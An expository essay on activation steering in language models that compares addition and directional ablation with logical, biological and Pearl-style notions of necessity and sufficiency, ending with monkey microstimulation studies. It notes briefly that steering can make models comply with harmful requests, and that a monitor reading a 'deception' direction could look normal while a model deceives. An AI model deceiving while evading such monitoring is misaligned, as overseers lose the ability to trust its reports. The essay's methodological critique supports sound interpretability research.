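# Sufficiency and Necessity Evidence in Steering the Behaviour of AI Models

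## Steering experiments and the claim that a model uses a feature

Activation steering changes what an AI language model does by editing the numbers the model computes while it processes a text. The prompt and the model's parameters (the numbers fixed by training) stay the same. Researchers have steered chat models into refusing harmless requests, complying with harmful ones, and declining questions they would otherwise answer. Much of the appeal is practical. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* that retraining a model is expensive and can damage unrelated skills, while steering needs no retraining.

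Researchers also use steering to infer how a model produces a behaviour, much as neuroscientists stimulate a patch of brain to see what behaviour appears, or study an injury to see what behaviour disappears. Suppose that adding a certain pattern of numbers makes a model refuse, and that deleting the same pattern makes it stop refusing. These results do not establish that the model relies on the pattern whenever it refuses, because an edit can change a behaviour through a mechanism the model does not ordinarily use.

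### Activations and directions

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that each change them. The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) focuses on a seven-billion-parameter model whose activations each have 3,584 entries. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

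Current language models are mostly transformers, a design in which a layer adds to the vector it receives and does not replace it. A layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network known as an MLP works on each token separately. Leaving out some scaling steps, the vector x at one token changes like this:

next x = x + (output of attention) + (output of the MLP)

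The running total is called the residual stream. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, calls it a shared communication channel, since every part of the model reads from the stream and adds its output back to it. This makes steering easy, because a researcher who adds a vector to the stream is doing what each layer already does, and nothing in the stream marks where a contribution came from.

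Steering rests on the hypothesis that a model represents many concepts as directions. A direction is a vector r of length 1 in the space of activations. The strength of a concept in an activation h is measured by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing the results, written rᵀh. A concept seldom corresponds to a single entry. Zhao describes a common explanation, that a model can store more concepts than its vectors have entries by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles. This causes interference, because when two directions overlap slightly, pushing an activation along one also shifts the reading on the other.

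How does anyone find such a direction? *Selective Steering* (2026) describes the difference of means as the most established method. The researcher assembles two sets of prompts that differ in the feature of interest, for instance harmful requests and harmless ones, runs the model on all of them, and records the activation at a chosen layer and token. Averaging within each set gives two mean vectors, μ₊ for the prompts with the feature and μ₋ for those without it. Subtracting one from the other and scaling the result to length 1 gives the direction:

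d = μ₊ − μ₋, and r = d / ‖d‖

where ‖d‖ is the length of d. Each layer and token position yields its own candidate, and researchers often keep whichever one steers best on a separate set of prompts. Nothing in this arithmetic ensures that the result carries only the intended concept. If the harmful prompts also happen to be longer, or mention people more often, d will contain some of that as well.

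A common alternative is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers then search the list for a direction that responds to the concept they are studying. The edits work the same way whichever method supplied r.

### The two edits

Activation addition pushes the activation along the direction by a chosen amount α:

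h' = h + αr

Directional ablation measures how much of the activation lies along the direction and takes exactly that much away:

h' = h − r(rᵀh)

A hypothetical model with three numbers per activation can illustrate both. Its mean activation is (5, 5, 1) on prompts it refuses and (2, 1, 1) on prompts it answers. The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so the unit vector in that direction is r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). If a new prompt has the activation h = (2, 1, 4), its component along r is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 4 = 2.

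For an activation of (2, 1, 4) and a feature direction r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), addition with α = 5 adds 5r, which is (3, 4, 0), and gives (5, 5, 4). The dot product of the activation and r is 2, so ablation subtracts 2r, which is (1.2, 1.6, 0), and gives (0.8, −0.6, 4). The last entry stays at 4 in both cases because the last entry of r is zero.

| Activation | Vector | Reading along r |
|---|---|---|
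| Mean, prompts the model refuses | (5, 5, 1) | 7 |
| Mean, prompts the model answers | (2, 1, 1) | 2 |
| New prompt, no edit | (2, 1, 4) | 2 |
| New prompt, addition with α = 5 | (5, 5, 4) | 7 |
| New prompt, ablation | (0.8, −0.6, 4) | 0 |

Addition moves every activation by the same distance, while ablation moves each one as far as needed to bring its reading to zero, so the two edits are not opposites. Zero may not be a normal reading, either. In the example, prompts that the model answers have an average reading of 2, so ablation gives a refused prompt a reading below the average of either set instead of making it resemble an ordinary answered prompt.

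Addition has a similar problem at the other end, because the researcher chooses α. With α = 50, the same prompt becomes (32, 41, 4) and has a reading of 52, while the prompts the model refuses average 7. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, call the values a feature takes on ordinary inputs its "natural range". They warn that an edit far beyond that range may activate pathways the model does not ordinarily use.

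The edits often differ in extent as well. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) added their direction at one layer but ablated it at every layer, in both cases across all tokens. Ablating at every layer makes sense because later layers can write the direction back into the residual stream, which could undo an ablation at a single layer. But it means that successful addition and successful ablation can come from interventions of quite different extent.

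### From an edit to a claim about the model

The argument that researchers build on these edits has four steps:

1. The direction tracks a concept: activations on prompts with the concept have a higher reading than activations on prompts without it.
2. Adding the direction produces the behaviour that goes with the concept.
3. Deleting the direction stops the behaviour.
4. Therefore the model uses the direction to produce the behaviour.

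Tracking is observational evidence and supports very little on its own. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish the information a network contains from the information its later computations use. For example, a network can encode grammatical properties of a sentence that play no part in the task it learned. A direction found by the difference of means almost automatically passes the tracking test on the prompts used to compute it, so the test is informative only on new prompts.

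Researchers test whether a model uses a feature by adding or ablating the corresponding direction in its activations. On the usual reading, set out in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), addition tests whether the direction is sufficient to induce a behaviour, and ablation gives complementary evidence that it is necessary. Arditi and colleagues ran both tests and concluded that their refusal direction was "both necessary and sufficient". Zhao qualifies both terms, holding that ablation suggests necessity only for the range of prompts tested and steering suggests sufficiency only in a particular context.

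Addition and ablation together show that editing the feature changes the behaviour. The fourth step concludes that the model uses the feature, meaning that its own computation of the behaviour depends on it, which neither experiment measured. Che and Li argue that studies which validate a feature by steering have tested only whether it can control the behaviour. Shih and colleagues make the more general point that two runs of a model can reach the same answer by different computations. For example, an added vector may push the output towards a refusal without recreating the internal state that precedes an ordinary refusal.

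Ablation tests the model's own workings more directly, because it acts on values that the model computed, but its results can still have several explanations. If deleting a direction stops refusals, the direction might carry the model's assessment that a request is harmful. It might instead trigger the wording of a refusal after another part of the model has made that assessment, or the deletion might have disturbed something else that refusals depend on. Hu and colleagues describe this as the gap between causal relevance and causal role, and a single comparison of refusal rates before and after the deletion cannot show which explanation is correct.

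Being able to steer a model with a feature does not show that the model uses it, and this matters for safety work. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that steering may suppress the symptoms of a problem without changing the computation that causes them. Similarly, a developer who monitors a "deception" direction that the model does not rely on could see a normal reading while the model deceives.

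### Why many studies stop after addition

The simplest reason many steering studies test only addition is that they aim to control a model, and addition is enough for that. A company that wants less toxic text can measure toxicity before and after the edit without knowing whether the model normally uses the direction. Some studies are explicit about this narrower scope. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), which compares sources for the steering vector, uses only plain addition and lists projection-based methods, which include directional ablation, among the things it does not evaluate.

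Ablation is also harder to use than addition. It requires a behaviour that the model already shows. If a model behaves badly in 2 responses out of 100, even a perfect ablation can remove only those 2, and distinguishing that result from chance takes a great many samples. Adding the feature could produce bad behaviour in any of the other 98. An ablation that changes nothing is also hard to interpret, since another part of the model may be able to produce the same behaviour.

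None of this would matter if authors claimed only that steering can control behaviour, but their wording often implies that the model itself uses the steered feature. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a "largely unexamined assumption" that the effect of steering reflects the real causal role of the direction. It reports that adding a component at right angles to a steering vector can produce behaviour indistinguishable from the original. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the experiment has found the one direction the model uses.

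Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tried to measure the gap between wording and evidence in interpretability research generally. They reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their methods allowed. The figure depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and they attributed the mismatch to unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings. They call what steering does establish a "control handle". Lin and Liu (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, examined ten papers and found none with a section stating the assumptions under which its causal claims would hold. They chose the ten by hand, so the result is weak evidence of how common the omission is, although the sample includes some of the field's best-known work. Neither audit looked at steering studies separately.

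### The comparison with brain experiments

Neuroscientists have used this pair of experiments for much longer. They stimulate neurons by passing a current through an electrode, or by shining light on neurons genetically altered to respond to it (optogenetics). They lesion tissue by destroying it, though many now prefer to silence it temporarily with a drug or light. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) compares optogenetics to the causal methods used on language models, and *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) traces those methods to lesion studies. In this comparison, activation addition corresponds to stimulation and directional ablation to a lesion.

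Experiments on models have large practical advantages over experiments on brains, and Chris Olah listed several in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Researchers can record every neuron in a network on as many inputs as they like, without noise or fatigue, and return to the same neurons later. Laboratories in different countries can study the same network, whereas no two animals have the same brain and a neuroscientist soon loses access to any particular cell. Switching off an edit also restores the original model. A researcher can therefore run one prompt three times, unedited, with the feature added, and with it ablated, and know that nothing else differed between the runs.

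The model's complete recovery between runs is a limited advantage, because within a run the later layers still respond to the edited layer's output. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers deleted attention heads (the separate units that make up a layer's attention) and later components partly compensated for the loss. This compensation can happen while the model computes a single token.

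Better access also does not settle what an effect means. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on the exchange of methods between neuroscience and machine learning, describes the usual inference in brain research that if stimulating or silencing certain neurons changes a behaviour in a specific way, those neurons are responsible for it. The essay reports that researchers have found cases in artificial networks where such interventions linked a function to the wrong part of the system, and suggests that neuroscientists should worry about their own results too.

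Directional ablation also differs from a lesion in what it removes. A lesion removes tissue and everything that tissue did, while directional ablation leaves every attention head and MLP in place and working, and removes only one pattern that any number of them may write or read. Deleting a whole attention head would be closer to a lesion. A direction is spread across the entire activation vector and can appear at any token and in many layers, so an experiment that deletes it everywhere may show that a behaviour depends on the pattern without showing which parts of the model are involved.

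## What "sufficient" and "necessary" mean when the evidence is an experiment

In logic, a condition P is sufficient for Q if Q holds in every case where P does. Q is then necessary for P, since P never holds without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* illustrates both relations with the traditional definition of a Cockney. Under that definition, everyone born within the sound of the Bow Bells is a Cockney and nobody else is, so a single exception would refute it.

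Experimenters use the same words in a weaker sense. When Arditi and colleagues described their refusal direction as both necessary and sufficient, they were summarising what happened when they ablated and added it on particular sets of prompts. If a model answered some harmful request despite a high reading along the direction, the direction would not be sufficient in the logician's sense, but the experimental result would stand. Biologists have argued about whether this looser usage causes problems, and much of the argument also applies to language models.

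### The dispute among biologists

The phrase "necessary and sufficient" appears in some 3,500 papers a year across genetics, cell biology and neuroscience, according to the *Nature* editorial *The phrase 'necessary and sufficient' blamed for flawed neuroscience* (2018). The editorial was a response to *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary* by Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), who call the biological usage a logical fallacy and blame it for wrong conclusions, especially in neuroscience.

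Their objection is to the "and" in "necessary and sufficient". Having four equal sides and four equal angles is enough to make a polygon a square, and every square has these properties. Experiments on genes, however, test sufficiency and necessity separately. Deleting a gene tests whether a process occurs without it, while adding the gene tests whether it can start the process. If either of two genes can start a process, adding one starts it but deleting one doesn't stop it, so a gene can be sufficient without being necessary. Flies need the gene *eyeless* to develop a retina, and biologists often describe it as necessary and sufficient, but a fly with the gene will not develop a retina unless other genes and factors contribute.

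The Yoshiharas think the confusion has done real harm. Neuroscientists define a command neuron as one that is necessary and sufficient to initiate a behaviour, and hardly any neuron meets that standard when they apply it strictly. The Neurocritic's *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons* (2018), a blog post, repeats the Yoshiharas' count of three, one each in the lobster, the sea slug *Aplysia* and the fruit fly. The Mauthner cell, which triggers a fast escape reflex in fish and amphibians, is not among them. In the Yoshiharas' view, a useful concept lost credibility because of a criterion borrowed from logic. They propose "indispensable and inducing" as a replacement, but they mainly advise avoiding such formulas and stating the limits of what each experiment suggests.

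Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, reply that geneticists use the phrase as shorthand for the results of two kinds of experiment and never meant it as a definition. A gene is necessary for a process if a loss-of-function mutation prevents the process, and sufficient if a gain-of-function mutation makes the process occur to excess, or at a time or place where it normally would not. Neither result implies that the process must occur wherever the gene is active. They add that nobody who calls a gene sufficient thinks a piece of DNA in a test tube would do anything. In their view, "indispensable and inducing" replaces one shorthand with another.

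Anderson and Sternberg have the stronger argument about the wording, since a reader who knows the convention will not be misled by it. But they concede that neuroscience has a problem that genetics mostly avoids. A geneticist deletes and adds the same gene, whereas a neuroscientist usually activates and silences a whole population of neurons. One subset may produce the behaviour when stimulated, while the animal normally depends on a different subset. Even with the single pair of neurons that controls feeding in flies, activating one might be enough to start feeding, while stopping it might require silencing both. Anderson and Sternberg suggest calling such neurons "necessary and also sufficient, as a population". A direction in a language model looks more like a gene in this respect, because researchers add and delete the same vector. However, a difference of means can blend several features,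 so adding the vector might work through one feature and ablating it through another.

The Yoshiharas also doubt that evidence of necessity is very informative. Losing the neurons that control leg movements might make an animal less aggressive only because it has less energy. Anderson and Sternberg respond by distinguishing permissive factors from instructive ones. Petrol is permissive, because a car needs it but goes no faster on a full tank than on half a tank. The accelerator is instructive, because pressing it harder makes the car go faster. The car won't run without either, so only an experiment that increases a factor can show which kind it is. Similarly, a direction whose ablation stops refusals might be only permissive. A researcher could check by increasing the activation along that direction in small steps and seeing whether refusals become more frequent.

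"Sufficiency is always a conditional claim", Grace Lindsay writes in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited*. Neuroscientists have called a brainstem structure sufficient for the cries of mice, although no mouse could cry without lungs and vocal cords. Lindsay allows that this objection may be trivial, but a similar one applies inside the brain. Neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how neurons respond, can drastically change how a circuit functions, and an experimenter who activates one area seldom knows what state the downstream circuits are in. Another laboratory with a slightly different set-up may find those circuits in another state and reach the opposite conclusion. For Lindsay, the useful work is finding the conditions under which a sufficiency claim holds. In a language model, these include the prompt, the layer and the size of the edit, all of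 which a researcher can vary at will.

### Causes as parts of larger conditions

A cause is usually neither necessary nor sufficient for its effect in the logical sense. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) gives an account of what a cause is that philosophers still use. Suppose experts conclude that a short-circuit caused a house fire. They know the short-circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. They also know it was not sufficient, because the house would not have burned without flammable material nearby, or if a sprinkler had been in the right place. They mean that the short-circuit and certain other conditions were together sufficient for the fire, and that those other conditions would not have been sufficient without it.

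Mackie calls the short-circuit an INUS condition. The letters stand for an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a larger condition, which for its part is *unnecessary* but *sufficient* to bring about the result. In symbols, A is an INUS condition of a result when the result occurs if and only if

(A and X) or Y

where X stands for the other conditions that A needs, Y stands for all the other ways of getting the result, and neither A nor X is sufficient alone. To say that A caused the result on a particular occasion is then to say that A and X were present and that Y was absent. Mackie sums this up, with some qualifications, as the claim that A was necessary and sufficient "in the circumstances".

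The formula helps explain what steering experiments can find. Suppose the result is a refusal and A is a high reading along some direction. X might include a prompt laid out as a user's request and later layers that respond to the direction in the usual way. Y might include a separate route that responds to particular forbidden words. When a researcher adds the direction on a prompt the model would otherwise answer, Y must be absent, or the model would already be refusing. If the model now refuses, adding the direction was enough in those circumstances. If it still answers, part of X may have been missing. In an ablation experiment, the researcher starts with a prompt the model refuses and removes A. The refusal stops only if Y is absent, so a model that keeps refusing may still have been using A before the ablation.

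Finding an INUS condition is therefore a modest result. Inflammable material meets the definition as well as the short-circuit does, and so would many ordinary features of a network that it needs to produce a refusal. The definition also doesn't specify how often A makes the difference, which anyone comparing two directions will want to know.

### Necessity and sufficiency as probabilities

*Probabilities of causation*, a 1999 paper by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, defines both ideas as probabilities, for a cause and an effect that are each either present or absent. Let x mean that the feature is high and x' that it is low, and let y mean that the model refuses and y' that it answers. A subscript marks what would happen under an intervention, so yₓ means "the model would refuse if the feature were set high".

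- The probability of necessity is PN = P(y'ₓ' | x, y). Among cases where the feature is high and the model refuses, it is the share in which the model would have answered had the feature been low.
- The probability of sufficiency is PS = P(yₓ | x', y'). Among cases where the feature is low and the model answers, it is the share in which the model would have refused had the feature been high.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency is PNS = P(yₓ, y'ₓ'). Among all cases, it is the share in which the model would refuse with the feature high and answer with it low.

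PN therefore starts from cases that show the behaviour, as an ablation experiment does, and PS starts from cases that lack it, as an addition experiment does. A made-up example with 200 prompts shows how the two measures combine. A researcher runs each prompt without an edit and notes whether the feature is high or low, then runs it again with the feature switched to the other value.

| Feature without an edit | Response without an edit | Prompts | Edit | Responses that change |
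|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Refuses | 90 | Lower the feature | 72 |
| High | Answers | 10 | Lower the feature | 0 |
| Low | Answers | 95 | Raise the feature | 57 |
| Low | Refuses | 5 | Raise the feature | 0 |

Lowering the feature stops 72 of 90 refusals, so PN = 72/90 = 0.8. Raising it turns 57 of 95 answers into refusals, so PS = 57/95 = 0.6. Pearl proves that the three quantities obey an identity:

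PNS = P(x, y) · PN + P(x', y') · PS

Here that gives (90/200) × 0.8 + (95/200) × 0.6 = 0.36 + 0.285 = 0.645. Counting prompts gives the same answer, since (72 + 57)/200 = 129/200 = 0.645. The proof uses the fact that setting a feature to the value it already has changes nothing. The model answers 10 prompts with the feature high, so a high value does not make it refuse them, and they cannot count towards PNS whatever happens when the researcher lowers the feature. The 5 prompts that it refuses with the feature low cannot count either, because a low value does not make the model answer them.

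The model still refuses eighteen prompts when the feature is turned down, which suggests that something else can sustain those refusals. It still answers thirty-eight prompts when the feature is turned up, so on those prompts some other requirement was missing or something blocked the refusal. Pearl describes PS as measuring the presence of a process capable of producing the effect, and PN as measuring the absence of alternative processes that could sustain it. Adding an independent alternative cause does not change PS, and adding an independent inhibitor does not change PN.

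PN and PS can differ greatly. Pearl uses figures for children in southern Utah who lived through the fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada. Leukaemia killed 30 of 69,160 children with high exposure and 16 of 59,026 with low exposure. If the groups differed only in exposure and radiation never protected anyone, PN is about 0.375, meaning that a child who died after high exposure had roughly a 38 per cent chance of surviving without it. PS is about 0.00016, because almost every child would have survived high exposure. A single success rate for a steering vector can hide a similar difference.

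### Running the same prompt both ways

PN, PS and PNS all concern what would have happened to the same case under a different value of the cause. The children in Utah grew up with one level of exposure, and nobody can observe how the same children would have fared with the other. Pearl had to assume that the groups were comparable and that radiation never helped. Brain experiments have the same problem on a smaller scale. A neuroscientist can stimulate an animal on one trial and not on the next, but between trials the animal has learned something or grown tired, and its neurons are in a different state. The neuroscientist therefore measures the average result with stimulation and the average without it.

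This obstacle doesn't arise with a language model, because the model is deterministic up to the point where the program picks a token. If the program always picks the most probable token, or reuses the same random numbers, we can run the same prompt with the feature high and then low and observe both of the outcomes that PNS refers to, without assuming that two groups are comparable.

Average refusal rates alone would not have given an exact value for PNS. In the invented case, setting the feature high on all 200 prompts gives 90 + 57 + 5 = 152 refusals, a rate of 0.76. Setting it low on all of them gives 18 + 5 = 23, a rate of 0.115. Tian and Pearl (2000), in a paper also titled *Probabilities of Causation*, prove that two such rates only limit PNS to a range. Here, PNS must be at least the difference between the rates, 0.645, and at most the smaller of 0.76 and 1 − 0.115, which is 0.76.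 *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows such ranges by using partial knowledge of how the variables influence one another.

The range can be much wider. Pearl imagines a gambler betting on a fair coin. The gambler wins half the time with either bet, so the averages show no effect of the choice, but the other bet would have reversed every result, so PN and PS are both 1. If a bookmaker paid out at random, regardless of the bet, the averages would be the same but PN and PS would both be 0. Similarly, an edit that turned twenty refusals into answers and twenty answers into refusals would leave a model's refusal rate unchanged, and its effect would appear only in a prompt-by-prompt comparison.

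Joshi and colleagues use refusal to separate three kinds of claim: that an activation predicts refusal, that changing it alters the refusal rate under the conditions tested, and that changing it would have altered the response to one particular prompt. The paired runs provide evidence for the third kind, but each result holds only for that one run of the model, and extending it to other prompts requires knowing more about how the model works. The invented PN of 0.8 therefore describes these 90 refusals and might be quite different for requests in another language.

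The probability of sufficiency also depends on which values count as "high" and "low". Pearl's definitions assume a cause with two possible values, but a reading along a direction can take any value. A researcher who raises the reading to 7 is therefore measuring a different probability of sufficiency from one who raises it to 50.

### OR circuits and AND circuits

Tests of sufficiency and necessity can give different results even when the experimenter makes no mistakes. Suppose a very small circuit has two parts, A and B, and a behaviour occurs when A OR B is on. If both are off, switching on either part produces the behaviour, so each is sufficient. But neither is necessary, because the parts are redundant: when both are on, switching one off changes nothing, since the other still produces the behaviour.

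In one of Pearl's examples, two perfectly accurate riflemen fire when their captain signals, and the prisoner dies. Neither shot was necessary, because the other would have killed the prisoner, and PN is 0. Either shot would have been enough, so PS is 1. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* discusses a similar case in the dentate gyrus, a region of the hippocampus. In several studies, researchers had judged this region unnecessary for retrieving memories, but activating it can be sufficient for retrieval. A researcher who relied only on those studies might never have tried activating it.

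Suppose the behaviour requires both A and B. If both are on, switching off either one stops the behaviour, so each is necessary. Switching on only one when both are off has no effect, so neither is sufficient alone. But if B is already on in the cases the experimenter tests, switching on A is enough to produce the behaviour. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) treats fire as an AND circuit of a struck match and oxygen. Both are equally necessary, but they differ in their probability of sufficiency (PS). The PS of oxygen is roughly the probability that someone is striking a match, which is tiny. The PS of the match is roughly the probability that oxygen is present, which is close to 1, so the match looks like the cause. Similarly, a steering vector may look sufficient because every prompt in the test set supplies the other condition the behaviour requires.

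In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) apply this reasoning to language models. Activation patching runs a model on two prompts that differ in a chosen respect, such as "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome", and "The Louvre is in", which leads to "Paris". It then overwrites an activation in one run with the activation from the other. Copying an activation from the run that shows the behaviour into the run that does not is installation, which they call denoising, and it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction is removal, which they call noising, and it tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

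In an OR circuit, installing either A or B restores the behaviour, but removing only one has no effect. In an AND circuit, removing either one breaks the behaviour, but installing only one has no effect. A researcher who tests parts one at a time, using only installation or only removal, will therefore miss both A and B in one of these circuits. Testing parts in combination would find them, but even 20 parts form 190 pairs and more than a million possible groups. In real models, an attention head that depends on the output of an earlier head resembles an AND circuit, and backup heads, which take over when researchers disable the usual ones, resemble an OR circuit.

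A part can also be sufficient in this sense when it merely passes on a result. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by promoting "Prize". They compare this prompt with pairs of random words. Removal shows that both words, the head and the neuron are necessary. Installation shows that only the neuron is sufficient, because its output already contains the result of every earlier step. A steering vector at a late layer may work for the same reason. It can supply the end product of a computation, such as a decision to refuse, without showing how the model would have reached it.

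All of these conclusions depend on which two prompts are compared. If the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching finds the parts of the model that process Merkel and Biden differently. It misses parts that recognise a political leader or prepare to name a country, even if the answer depends heavily on them, because they do the same thing in both runs. Mackie made the same observation about ordinary causal questions. "What causes influenza?" may be about people in general, or about why only some of the people exposed to the virus fall ill, and the virus is an answer only to the first question. *PatchLens* (2026), a project that adapts these methods for non-experts, includes this restriction when it says that a patch that shifts the output shows the activation to be causally sufficient "in the target context".

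The circuits also simplify by treating behaviour as all or nothing. In practice, most parts of a model raise or lower the probability of a response by some amount. A bare statement that some component is sufficient leaves out how much of the behaviour was restored and what share of the model that took. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest weighing these two figures against each other. They consider restoring 80 per cent of a model's performance with 1 per cent of its components more impressive than restoring 90 per cent with 10 per cent.

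### A part that works only when forced

Redundancy is not the only way for a part to pass a test of sufficiency and fail a test of necessity. In another circuit, the behaviour occurs whenever

2A + 0.1Z > 1

where A is either 0 or 1, and Z naturally lies between 0 and 1. When A is 1, the total is at least 2 and the behaviour occurs whatever Z is. When A is 0, the total is at most 0.1 and it does not occur. Z makes no difference to anything the circuit does in normal operation. But if an experimenter forces Z to 20, it contributes 2, and the behaviour appears with A switched off.

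The experiment shows that Z can control the behaviour, which is enough for anyone who only wants to control it, but it does not show that the circuit uses Z. It is easy to infer this by mistake if Z is also higher whenever A is on, because a comparison of average activations would then pick out Z as a feature that tracks the behaviour. *Causal circuit explanations of behavior* (Gomez-Marin, 2017) makes a related complaint about neuroscience. It argues that manipulations of a circuit "re-produce" a behaviour in a given context, and that whether they reveal the conditions under which it occurs naturally remains an open question.

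Extreme values can also make an unnecessary component look necessary. If the experimenter forces Z down to −20 while A is on, the total is 2 − 2 = 0 and the behaviour stops. The table shows what an experimenter would see in each circuit.

| Circuit | Part and edit | Adding it, with the other part at 0 | Taking it away, with the other part at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | Either part, set to 1 or 0 | Behaviour appears | Behaviour continues |
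| A AND B | Either part, set to 1 or 0 | No behaviour | Behaviour stops |
| 2A + 0.1Z > 1 | A, set to 1 or 0 | Behaviour appears | Behaviour stops |
| 2A + 0.1Z > 1 | Z, set to 1 or 0 | No behaviour | Behaviour continues |
| 2A + 0.1Z > 1 | Z, set to 20 or −20 | Behaviour appears | Behaviour stops |

With extreme edits, Z gives the same results as A, the part that normally produces the behaviour on its own. If a researcher forces Z up to 20 but ablates it in the ordinary way, by setting it to 0, the behaviour appears under addition and continues under ablation. A redundant part in an OR circuit gives the same pair of results. So when adding a direction produces the behaviour but ablating it doesn't remove the behaviour, the direction may be one of several that the model relies on, or the model may never rely on it.

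Experimenters can tell the two possibilities apart by keeping the edit within the part's natural range. Setting a redundant part to 1, a value it often takes, still produces the behaviour, but setting Z to 1 adds only 0.1, which is too little to produce it. Experimenters can also ablate parts together. Deleting both members of an OR circuit stops the behaviour, whereas deleting Z along with A has no more effect than deleting A alone.

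## Stimulation experiments on brains

In microstimulation, a neuroscientist lowers a fine electrode into the brain and passes a current of a few millionths of an ampere through it, which makes some of the surrounding neurons fire. Like activation addition, microstimulation can produce a behaviour that does not normally depend on the stimulated part, as forcing Z to 20 did in the circuit. Around 1990, William Newsome and others at Stanford University designed stimulation experiments that avoid much of this weakness.

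### Shifting a monkey's judgement of motion

In the middle temporal area (MT) of the visual cortex, more than 90 per cent of neurons respond selectively to the direction of motion. A neuron's preferred direction is the one that makes it fire most, such as upwards. Neurons with similar preferred directions sit together in columns. Even a tiny current activates many neurons at once, but because of this arrangement an experimenter can excite mainly those that favour one direction.

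Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, describe training rhesus monkeys to judge the direction of moving dots. The monkey fixed its gaze on a point while a cloud of dots appeared to one side. A percentage of the dots moved together in one of two opposite directions, and the others jumped about at random. When the dots vanished, two lights came on, and the monkey reported the direction by looking at one of them. A correct answer earned it a drink. The researchers mostly used percentages close to the lowest at which the monkey could still judge the direction.

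Before each experiment, the researchers recorded from neurons around the electrode tip to find places where the preferred direction stayed constant over at least 150 micrometres of electrode travel. They then matched the display to the neurons at that site. The dots appeared in the neurons' receptive field (the part of the visual scene to which they respond) and moved at the neurons' preferred speed, in either the preferred direction or the opposite one. On a random half of the trials, the researchers stimulated the site with 10-microampere pulses, 200 a second, starting and stopping with the dots.

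If these neurons supply the evidence for the monkey's judgement, the current should act like extra dots moving in the neurons' preferred direction. At one site it affected choices as much as a change of 7.7 percentage points in the dots, and at another as much as a change of 20.1 points. Newsome and colleagues tested 62 sites in three monkeys and found a significant effect at 30 of them, compared with about three expected by chance. At 29 of the 30, the current biased choices towards the preferred direction. If the bias were equally likely to go either way at each site, a result this lopsided would occur about once in 35 million attempts.

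A logistic curve shows what such a shift means for individual choices. Let c be the percentage of dots moving together, positive for the preferred direction and negative for the opposite one, and let s be 1 with the current on and 0 with it off. Then

P(preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(c + Δs)))

where k sets how steeply choices depend on the dots and Δ is the shift. The table combines the two measured shifts with an invented k of 0.1.

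| Dots moving together | No current | Current, Δ = 7.7 | Current, Δ = 20.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% in the opposite direction | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 30% in the preferred direction | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The same current changes many choices when the dots are uninformative and far fewer when they clearly move the other way. If the current never turns a choice for the preferred direction into a choice against it, Pearl's probability of sufficiency is the share of opposite choices that the current would have reversed. For the larger shift, this is (0.88 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.76 when no dots move together, but only (0.27 − 0.05)/0.95 = 0.23 when 30 per cent of them move in the opposite direction. Any claim that the site is sufficient for a judgement of motion must therefore include what the monkey was looking at.

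### Why a bias is better evidence than an evoked movement

Stimulating the motor cortex can make an animal move, sometimes in complex and coordinated ways. These movements are hard to interpret because current applied almost anywhere along the route to the muscles might produce movement. In *Probing cortical function with electrical stimulation*, Graziano, Taylor and Moore answered a commentator who doubted that stimulating the cortex could reveal its function at all. They replied that this question should be asked of every method, and that a large body of recent work had successfully used stimulation for this purpose.

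Newsome's monkeys also responded with a movement, by looking at one of the lights, but the current probably didn't simply push their eyes towards it. The current stopped as the lights came on, before the monkey moved its eyes. The position of the light that stood for the preferred direction also varied widely from site to site. A push on the eyes would therefore have agreed with the neurons' preference at some sites and opposed it at others, which is hard to reconcile with 29 out of 30.

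Two further tests showed that the effect was specific to the neurons stimulated. The preferred direction in MT occasionally reverses over a very short distance. On one pass of the electrode, Newsome and colleagues stimulated both sides of such a reversal, at sites only 250 micrometres apart, and biased the monkey's choices in opposite directions. They also stimulated neurons whose receptive field did not cover the dots, and the effect shrank greatly or disappeared. A general disturbance, such as startling or distracting the monkey, would not depend on location in this way.

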